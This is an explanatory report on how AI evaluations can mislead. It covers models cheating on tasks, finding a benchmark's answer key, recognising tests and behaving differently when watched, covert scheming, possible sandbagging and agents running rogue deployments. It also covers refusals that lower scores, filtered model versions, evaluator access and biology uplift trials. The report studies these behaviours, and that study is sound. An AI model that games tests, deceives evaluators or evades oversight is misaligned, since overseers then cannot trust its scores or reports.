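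Asking the model whether it cheated does not work well. In AISI's experiments, models described their attempts as wrong less than half the time, and sometimes may have misunderstood the rules. Reading their written reasoning did not work much better. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of the actions in question, because it decides when to reason in writing. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of anything unauthorised in 40% of cases.

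Transcripts can also show that a score is too low. In an earlier study, AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts from nine models, which each made ten attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks. One model, labelled B4, refused the task in about 30% of its attempts. It sent its refusals through the tool for submitting answers, so the scoring program recorded them as wrong answers. AISI concluded that it could not say whether B4 could do the tasks it had not attempted. Three other models tended to give up partway, declaring the task impossible or asking the user for help. Two models that AISI had set to a high level of reasoning hardly reasoned at all.

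How much the refusals lowered B4's result depends on whether they were spread across tasks or concentrated on some of them. AISI counted a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each genuine attempt, it has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and still has a 79% chance if it refuses three of them. But if it refuses the same tasks every time, those tasks count as unsolved however capable it is. B4's refusals may have been concentrated, since it made almost no use of the command line or Python on seven of ten tasks that no model had solved.

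### Models that recognise a test

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had answered some questions from BrowseComp, a test of web research, by finding and using the answer key. The model had guessed from the questions' unusual specificity that they came from a benchmark, then worked out which one. An ordinary user's question has no answer key to find, so the score on those BrowseComp questions overstated how well the model would do in normal use.

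Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, give this kind of gap a definition. Let P_T be the average rate of some behaviour when the situation looks like a test, and P_D the rate when the same task looks like ordinary use. The evaluation differential is

ED = P_T − P_D

A simple proof shows that an average score cannot reveal the differential between how often a model shows a behaviour in tests and how often it does so in ordinary use. Suppose one model always shows the behaviour in tests and never in ordinary use, and another shows it half the time in both. An evaluator who samples the two situations equally and reports the average gets 50% for each model, although the differential is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. Most evaluators have even less information than the proof assumes, because they measure only P_T, the rate in tests.

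The paper is most useful for showing which conclusions still hold when a model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use. If a model has done something in a test, it can do it, at least under those conditions. Estimates of how often it will do so in ordinary use become less certain, and a claim that the rate stays below some limit may be false. In the paper's invented example, a model schemes (acts covertly against its instructions) in 5% of test runs, and the limit is 10%. If the differential (the test rate minus the rate in ordinary use) is −20 points, the model passes the test but schemes 25% of the time in ordinary use, well over the limit.

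Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend that evaluators repeat the task in a setting that resembles ordinary use, and remove the clues that it is a test one at a time to see which ones matter. Where nobody can build such a setting, they treat the differential as undetermined. They say this is typical of specially built attack scenarios, so the differential would be undetermined for many dangerous capability evaluations. They applied their method only to published reports and measured no new differentials.

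Developers publish how often models seem to recognise a test. The figures below for OpenAI's models come from its system card for Astra, which includes tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deception in AI models. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the figure for Opus 4.7, and *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, gives the figure for Mythos Preview.

| Model | Where measured | Sign of recognition | Rate |
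|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | replayed coding work | written reasoning | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | replayed coding work | written reasoning | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests, "xhigh" effort | written reasoning | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, "xhigh" effort | written reasoning | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, "max" effort | written reasoning | 50.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | one alignment test | stated by the model | about 9% |
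| Claude Mythos Preview | main behavioural tests | internal activity | about 29% |

Only rows from the same tests can be compared, and in both of those comparisons Astra recognised tests more often than the earlier model. Checking only a model's written reasoning probably misses many cases. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that when Anthropic looked at a model's internal activity instead, it found signs of recognition in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations.

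A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. The best evidence that it can comes from work by OpenAI and Apollo on training models not to scheme. The training reduced covert behaviour, but covert behaviour rose again when researchers suppressed the model's reasoning about being tested. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw in Astra were not substantial evidence either way, and OpenAI says that tests in which a model reasons about how it will be graded can be treated like tests it saw in training. However, OpenAI found 53% fewer serious problems with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol across 54,218 replayed coding tasks. The reduction was 57% after OpenAI removed the cases in which either model had mentioned being tested, so recognition that the models mentioned does not explain the improvement.

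Most of these figures come from tests of how models behave, not of what they can do. A model that recognizes a capability test could sandbag. OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected when instructed to, but that is not evidence that it does so unprompted. Recognizing a test could also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In AISI's simulated hacking challenges, Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and was sometimes right about the flaws it noticed. If it attacks outside targets only when it has correctly concluded that they are fake, the 60 attacks in 499 runs overstate the danger. AISI is running further experiments to test this.

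## Which version of the model the evaluator can reach

When GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest cyber range, AISI had switched off the model's safeguards. Ordinary users can't do that, so the result shows what the model can do, not what most people could get it to do. A company can offer one model in several versions, and testers may be able to use only one of them.

### Four versions, four threats

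A model's *weights* are the internal parameters it acquires in training. Companies put the same weights, or nearly the same, behind different controls.

| Version | How it differs | Threat it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | The model refuses some requests, and separate filters, called classifiers, check what goes in and out | Ordinary misuse by anyone with an account |
| Version for approved users | The company lifts some filters for organisations it has vetted | Misuse by a trusted user, or by someone who takes over that user's account |
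| Helpful-only version | The company leaves out the training that teaches the model to refuse | An attacker who gets past every refusal |
| The weights | Whoever holds them can run the model without filters and train it further | Theft, or a developer that publishes the weights |

Evaluators learn very little about what a thief could do with the weights when the public product fails a hacking test. The helpful-only version is a better guide, but it may still understate the danger, because a thief can also train the model to be better at hacking. OpenAI warns in the system card for its open-weight gpt-oss models that determined attackers could do this. But a helpful-only score overstates what an amateur with a subscription can do, as long as the filters work.

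### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model as two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable is for general use, and its classifiers trigger on hacking, biology and chemistry, work to build frontier AI models, and distillation (training another model on Fable's answers). Mythos has the relevant safeguards lifted, and at launch it was available only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing.

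No customer can buy a version of the model with all its filters off, even through Mythos. Heloir Yan points out in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Mythos lifts only the hacking filters and a separate biology programme lifts only the biology ones.

When a filter triggers, the result depends on how the user reaches the model. In some of Claude's apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The newsletter Natural20 reports that this happens in less than 5% of sessions, and that the API blocks the request unless the developer has set up a fallback. The filter on frontier AI development was invisible at first. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's notice that it would limit the model's effectiveness at such work, and its reversal a few days later, when it promised that users would see every fallback. An outsider who tested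 Fable's AI research skills on launch day could have recorded a poor result without knowing that a filter had caused it.

Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scores far higher than Opus 4.8 on hacking skills such as writing exploits, and modestly higher than Mythos Preview. Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8 on hacking because its filters trigger and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Where the filters don't trigger, Fable and Mythos score about the same. Anthropic chose which version to test according to the context and labelled the results, but two days after the release it corrected charts for three benchmarks that were labelled "Mythos" where they should have been labelled "Fable".

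Outsiders had less evidence. *Behold Mythos!*, a news report from the launch, found no independent evaluations of Mythos 5. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had tested Fable 5 with fallback to Opus 4.8 and scored it four points higher than Opus 4.8 alone. When a question triggered a filter, Opus 4.8 answered it in both tests.

The filters can change as well as the model, as they did with the next pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's safeguards are designed to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, except that Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in source code. Fable 5.1 could therefore score higher than Fable 5 on a hacking test that includes such tasks, even if the underlying model were no better at them.

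### What a filtered score measures

Suppose a model solves a share p of the tasks in a hacking test, a weaker fallback model solves a share w, and the filters trigger on a share b. If the filters trigger equally often on easy and hard tasks, the public product's score is

S = (1 − b)p + bw

when the weaker model takes over, and

S = (1 − b)p

when the system blocks the request.

Suppose the strong model solves 80% of the tasks on a test, the fallback model solves 30%, and the filters trigger on 90%. Testers without filters would get 80%, users of the app would get 35%, and users of an API that blocks requests would get 8%. All three scores could be reproducible. If the next version of the strong model solved every task, the app's score would rise only from 35% to 37%. If the company instead replaced the fallback model with one that solved half the tasks, the app's score would rise to 53%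 with no change in the model the test is supposed to measure.

The filters matter even more in long attacks, because an agent sends many requests and any one of them can trigger a filter. If each request independently has a 5% chance of triggering one, a 50-request attack will trigger none about 8% of the time.

A filtered score is still the right estimate of ordinary misuse, provided nobody breaks the filters. Anthropic calls breaking Fable 5's hacking safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". In the imaginary test, a way past them would at once raise the score an attacker could reach from 35% to 80%. Evaluators therefore need to test the model without filters and also to attack the filters. AISI did both on the Fable and Mythos model before its release.

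In biology too, testers with access only to the public Fable would mostly have been measuring Opus 4.8, although Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give significant uplift to well-resourced attackers.

### How far published studies lag

Academic researchers often test models that are neither the newest nor the strongest on sale. In *Frontier Lag*, David Gringras, who also ran the scaffolding study, and Misha Salahshoor measured how far behind the tested models were. They searched OpenAlex, a database of academic publications, for papers on language models from January 2022 to April 1, 2026. Of the 112,303 candidates they found, 18,574 evaluated a model. They compared the tested models with the best publicly available model at the time of testing, using Epoch AI's capability index, which is set so that GPT-5 scores 150.

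For the 12,668 papers that could be scored, the median gap was 10.45 points, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart on the same index.

The size of the gap is much less certain than its existence. Only 18.4% of the papers with full text available gave the date of testing, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of them. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score, the median gap was 3.52 points, a third of the headline figure. Researchers who report their dates may be more careful to choose a recent model, so the smaller gap doesn't prove that the estimated dates are wrong.

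Part of the gap comes from testing a cheaper model from the same family, such as GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o was available. The settings add a further gap that the index can't measure. Only 21.2% of the full papers on models that can reason before answering reported whether reasoning was on. If nine settings each preserved 90% of a model's performance and acted independently, together they would preserve only 39%. But Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that, in practice, one setting can make up for another.

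The audit did not rerun any of the studies with better models, and it notes that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". The studies cover medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, not weapons or hacking. But about half of their abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general, and a policymaker who reads that AI can't do something may be reading about a cheap model with its reasoning switched off. The audit counts only publicly available models as the frontier, so the gap to the best models in existence is wider still.

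### Three levels of access

Independent evaluators who work with a company before a release usually get more access than the public product gives, but how much more varies. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access to clarify what "appropriate" access means, since the European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires it but does not define it.

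| Level | What testers can do with the model | What the company tells them | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it with filters on or off, use a helpful-only version and earlier versions from training, and read its reasoning | The standing instructions, the subjects in the training data, and brief statements about its own tests | Basic assurance, with obvious dangers likely to show up |
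| AL2 | Also train it on their own data, change how it picks each token, and see the probability of each token | Also its test methods and settings | A more reliable estimate of what the model can do, and a harder test of its safeguards |
| AL3 | Also inspect and change its internal activity, and train it towards any goal they choose | Also full internal test reports and details of the training data | The most accurate estimate available, including checks for sandbagging |

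Token probabilities make rare behaviour easier to find. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With AL2 access, the tester can calculate the probability of that answer directly. AL2 is also the lowest level at which testers can imitate a thief who retrains the model. If testers fail to elicit a capability at AL1, that is therefore weak evidence that someone with stolen weights would fail too, however many times the testers repeat the evaluation.

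AL3 is mostly a proposal. Researchers have used this kind of access to find hidden abilities in open-weight models, but Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried it on a closed model. They worked from public information, so they may have missed private arrangements. They think companies could clearly provide AL2 today.

All three levels give testers at least 20 working days. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which falls short of even AL1. In so little time, testers can run existing tests but can seldom build a new scaffold or repeat a failed run. But if testing takes longer, the company may keep changing the model, and the version it releases may differ from the one the testers had.

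### Reading the reasoning and questioning the developer

Evaluators can learn more about a model when they have access to more than its answers to their queries. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR added to its usual tests of GPT-5 by having an AI system review the model's written reasoning. The review found many cases of cheating and helped METR decide that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. From the scores alone, METR would have found it much harder to tell a model that couldn't do a task from one that was failing it on purpose.

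METR also sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and the answers increased its confidence that the scores and the reasoning were not misleading. In its later evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR listed the subjects OpenAI's statements covered, including the capabilities OpenAI expected and the pressures the model had faced in training. A developer knows things about these subjects that tests don't reveal. For instance, reasoning free of suspicious thoughts is poor evidence if the developer trained the model to leave them out.

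METR based its conclusions about both models partly on these statements, which readers can't check. It removed some of the checklist's details and some longer extracts of reasoning from its public report on GPT-5, though METR's Sato wrote that none of the redactions affected the conclusions.

By June 2026, METR had more access and was blunter about the limits of that access. OpenAI gave it the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. It did not use this right to change METR's conclusions, but METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR also worried that a future model might misbehave less in tests only because it had learned to avoid detection. Evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems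 to rule this out.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models and told it how their staff used them. According to its *Progress Report March* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. Nobody could have reached that conclusion by testing only the public products.

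### Evaluators inside the companies

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued in September that tests of a finished model come too late. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo called for evaluators who work inside the company with the same access as employees.

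In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. METR is allowed to say whether redactions affected its findings. In its first report, in November, METR said that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

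OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, names four organisations, with narrower tasks:

- Apollo is checking whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work at OpenAI for four months.
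- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and plans to test the company's monitoring.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

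These projects could show whether a model is likely to hold back in tests of how well it can hack or help make a weapon, though none of them sets out to measure those abilities.

The limits on publication matter most for models that the public can't use. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its team will have access to at least one internal-only model but may not publish results about it. The complete findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce calls the access "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information but may not request them just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or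 Apollo can establish it independently. Both organisations can tell readers how the restrictions affected their conclusions.

Critics thought this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

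### Why developers restrict access

Security is the strongest reason to restrict evaluators' access. An evaluator with a helpful-only model could use it in real attacks, and so could anyone who breaks into the evaluator's systems. Token probabilities can also reveal details of a model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues answer that evaluators can do most of this work through an API or on the company's premises, so that the weights never leave the company's servers. They suggest using temporary accounts, logging everything the evaluators do, and giving each person only the access they need.

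Evaluators have taken their own precautions. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. Even so, in 2026 attackers stole one of METR's API keys, which gave access to public models, and later systematically probed its public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

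Companies also want to keep commercial secrets. Anthropic says some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It addresses this by letting evaluators see the evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions. METR accepts that developers may check reports for secrets. The disagreement is over who decides what counts as a secret, since the same information can be valuable to a competitor and essential to the argument that a model is safe.

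Expense and effort are a stronger reason to refuse some kinds of access than others. Embedded evaluators need desks, equipment and the time of busy engineers, and a long evaluation can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated liaison and standard terms to save time on negotiation. But a company that already has a helpful-only version for its own tests, as Anthropic does, should be able to give a few outsiders API access to it with little extra expense or effort.

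Evaluators also have to decide whether to let the company pay them. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing, equipment and workspace. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, but says pooled or government funding would be better.

Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, argues that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Deeper access can make tests harder to repeat. Anyone with an account can rerun a test on a public model, but if Transluce finds something alarming in an internal OpenAI model, only people OpenAI gives access to can check the result.

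## Biology tests and the laboratory trials that followed them

Even an evaluator with complete access to a model can test only part of the danger in biology, because making a pathogen requires a person to do laboratory work by hand. A hacking agent, by contrast, can carry out a whole attack on a test network. Evaluators began by testing how much the models knew, which was easier to test.

### What a low score ruled out

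The early biology tests supported a simple argument. A novice who wants to make a virus needs expert-level advice, and a model that does much worse than experts on expert questions can't give it reliably, so the model can't help the novice much. A co-author of the largest laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), says that until recently companies could rely on such results to help rule out risks.

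In this argument, a model needs knowledge to help a novice, but knowledge alone is not enough. A model may know more virology than any virologist and still be of little use to someone who can't describe what has gone wrong in a dish of cells. A low score is therefore good evidence of safety, provided the testers elicited what the model knew, but a high score is much weaker evidence of danger.

A made-up example shows how such a test can lose its value. Suppose that 95% of the models that could guide a novice would outscore experts, and only 10% of the models that couldn't would do so. A score below the experts' then multiplies the odds that a model can't guide a novice by 18. A few years later, the questions are the same and the scores are just as repeatable, but models have so much more knowledge that 90% of those that couldn't guide a novice outscore experts too. A score above the experts'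 now multiplies the odds that a model could guide a novice by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. An evaluator who started at 50% would move only to about 51%.

### From multiple choice to virology

The simplest biology tests are multiple-choice questions about facts, such as the biology parts of MMLU and GPQA, two general knowledge tests. Parts of LAB-Bench cover troubleshooting a laboratory procedure and planning routine genetic engineering. Justen (*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, 2025) ran 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight biology tests, ten times each. The best models outperformed experts on several of the hardest tests.

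SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, built the Virology Capabilities Test to measure practical know-how. Its 322 questions are mostly about experiments that have gone wrong, and some include images. To get a question right, the test-taker must pick every true statement from a list of four to ten. Random guessing would succeed once in 16 tries on a list of four and once in 1,024 on a list of ten.

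SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from a virology test chosen to match their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions they had answered. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, also beat the median virologist, so when the test came out in 2025, it could not have shown that the best models available knew less than a typical expert.

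In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with the biology filters switched off. The model scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Models still get nearly half of the questions wrong, so the test can be used to distinguish better models from worse ones. But the safety argument depended on comparing models with experts, and no expert scored high enough to serve as a benchmark for new models.

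SecureBio's public dashboard covers more than three years of models from nine companies, and SecureBio runs its evaluations in identical configurations so that the scores are comparable. This makes the trend trustworthy, but a low score can only suggest that a model lacks a capability while models still score low. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a SecureBio researcher describes many biology tests as "pretty much saturated".

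Refusals also make the scores harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions on SecureBio's test about dangerous human pathogens. It outscored GPT-5.5 on the questions it did answer, but those may have been easier than the rest. GPT-5.5 hardly ever refused a written question, but it often refused longer tasks that required biology software. Some of those refusals still contained much of the answer. On one task GPT-5.5 declined in every run and still scored points, so the refusal rate overstates how much protection the refusals gave.

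### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether people who use a model can benefit from its knowledge. They recruited 57 biology novices. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy and worked through written tests for two months. They alternated between tasks with AI models and tasks with only ordinary web search. The other 47 had a scientific background and could program. Each worked in only one of the two conditions and typically did one long task. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

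Novices with models were roughly 3.4 times as accurate as novices without them, with accuracy rising from about 5% to just over 17%. The headline figure of 4.16 times (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, which makes the effect look a little larger than it was. Novices with models did better on seven of the eight tests. The exception was a long virology problem, where they scored 53% and novices without models scored 58%. Zhang and colleagues had given the participants the key scientific paper for that problem, which probably left less for the models to contribute. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken.

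The table compares scores on three of SecureBio's tests. The comparison is rough, because experts often answered only some of the questions.

| Test | Subject | Experts | Novices with 2025 models | GPT-5.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 22.2% | 27.7% | 52.0% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work on high-concern pathogens | 31.0% | 41.3% | 64.7% |
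| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common molecular biology methods | 32.5% | 25.3% | 56.2% |

The novices often did worse than the models they were using. On the molecular biology test, a 2025 model working alone scored 49%, about twice the score of novices with models. The novices may have rejected good answers or asked poor questions. Few seem to have struggled to get past the safeguards, since 89.6% of those with models showed no sign of difficulty.

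Ten people is a very small sample, even if each answers many questions. Some participants had experience of evaluating AI models, which most novices lack, and a few found test questions posted in full online. The study also took place entirely on a screen, so it measured whether novices could give the right answer but not whether they could do the laboratory work.

### Novices in a laboratory

Earlier trials of hands-on laboratory work had ten or fewer participants or lasted only a short time. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a much larger one in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with almost no laboratory experience were randomly assigned to two groups. One group, of 76 people, could use the internet but not AI. The other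 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. All participants had four hours of training in using AI models before learning their group.

The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Staff told them the goal of each task but not how to reach it, and let them try as often as they liked. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from. Hong and colleagues had registered the main outcome in advance. It was completing the three middle tasks, which together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

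Four of the 77 people with models managed this (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no models (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the difference was not statistically significant. But the interval is very wide, and its upper limit corresponds to a success rate of about 17% with models, given the internet group's 6.6%.

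The models seem to have helped with individual steps. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059), and the group with models finished about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. They pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is suggestive at best.

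Fewer participants succeeded than almost everyone had expected. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting 18.8% to succeed without models and 40.4% with them, while experts and practised forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It still affected people's judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk converged once the forecasters had seen the results and one another's estimates.

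A common explanation for the result was *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which is consistent with that explanation. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' notebooks and chat logs and found another cause. It looked at the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose materials before any hands-on work. Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 people in the group with models as choosing correctly. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, so about four in five appeared to have failed at the hands-on work.

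The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had asked for both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 29 people had both the right materials and a workable method. Twelve of the 29 succeeded, or 41%, nearly twice the original 21%. The 29 may have been better than the others at laboratory work, so the others might not have done as well even with the right materials. Still, much of the failure came before the hands-on stage, at a step where the models often gave wrong advice.

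This affects how long the trial's result will hold. Choosing the materials is a computational problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. A better chatbot would change little if poor manual skill were the only obstacle. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on novices' inexperience as a protection.

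### The "zone of ambiguity"

On February 24, 2026, six days after the date on Active Site's paper, Anthropic (2026) used biology to explain why it was changing its safety policy. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but those results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity". It had supported "an extensive wet-lab trial" to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

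Anthropic doesn't name the trial. It was probably Active Site's, since its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped found. METR counts four frontier models released during the trial. The paper came out nearly six months after the last session.

Anthropic had applied its stricter safeguards anyway, as a precaution. The ambiguity did more harm to another aim of the policy, persuading other companies and governments to act, because a company has a weak case for telling others to respond when it isn't sure whether its own model has crossed a threshold.

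The trial could not establish whether models double a novice's chance of success. But a fivefold increase lies well outside its confidence interval, so the trial is strong evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make novices like these five times as likely to complete these tasks. If a policy had set its threshold at fivefold uplift in advance, the trial would have shown fairly clearly that those models fell below it. Applying that result to the models of February 2026 would have required further evidence.

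Developers are also building harder tests. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench in November 2026, with 100 tasks in which an agent interprets raw data from routine experiments. OpenAI says older tests rely on charts and images selected for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of several other tests. In one, GPT-6.2 Astra had to run a simulated laboratory project lasting several weeks and recover from its own mistakes.

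Harder tasks can distinguish between strong models again, but they don't show how much a model with a given score would help someone cause harm. OpenAI says it does not yet have an indicative threshold for concerning uplift on the simulated laboratory project. The virology test does have an expert baseline. OpenAI also asked two experts in pandemic science to try to get ideas for new threats from a helpful-only version of the model. They judged it weak at this, which is useful evidence of low capability, but it comes from two people who were told to use minimal prompts.

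### Measuring the person and the model together

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that uplift should be a core measure of AI safety, because a test of the model alone doesn't measure it. They recommend comparing three conditions: people working alone with ordinary tools, the model working alone, and people working with the model. If H, AI and HAI are the average scores in those conditions, the uplift ratio is

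U = HAI / H

and the synergy ratio is

S = HAI / max(H, AI)

For Zhang and colleagues' novices, U is about 5.4 (27.7/5.1) on the virology test. S is about 0.5 (25.3/49.2) on the molecular biology test, so the novices would have scored higher by copying the model's answers. U is only 0.79 for the main outcome in Active Site's trial, although the two trials used many of the same models. Anyone relying on the written tests alone would have expected far too much of novices in the laboratory, which is the best argument for running uplift trials.

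But the ratio is unstable when few people succeed without help. If three of the five people who succeeded in Active Site's internet group had failed, U would have been about 2. When H is zero, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given people an entirely new ability. In a small trial, it could easily be a false alarm. If 6.6% of novices can do a task unaided, a control group of ten has a 50% chance of including none of them, and then a single success with the model makes U infinite.

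A larger trial is the obvious remedy. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

where p and q are the success rates without and with the model, z₁ depends on how much risk of a false alarm the researchers accept, and z₂ on how much risk of missing a real effect. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, with a significance level of 0.05. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which sets out 33 guidelines for such trials, calls for a much stricter level of 0.005 for new causal claims. With p at 6.6%, the formula gives these group sizes.

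| Uplift to detect | Level 0.05 | Level 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | about 50 | about 80 |
| Twofold | about 530 | about 800 |

Active Site's trial was therefore large enough to look for fivefold uplift at the looser level, but far too small for twofold uplift. The trial cost $1.9 million. METR's post says that most of the cost is fixed and that skilled staff are harder to find than money, but recruiting 1,000 novices for eight weeks would be a much larger task.

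The disagreement over the significance level affects the cell culture result among regular attenders, which is significant at 0.05 but not at 0.005 (P = 0.025). The stricter level guards against reporting effects that aren't real, which has been a serious problem in psychology and medicine. Vaccaro and colleagues think safety research should worry more about the opposite mistake, because overlooking a dangerous model does more harm than a false alarm. Their position seems better for safety decisions, as long as researchers also report the effect size and its interval. They add that a trial with no significant difference does not prove safety. Researchers should instead test whether the effect lies within limits fixed beforehand.

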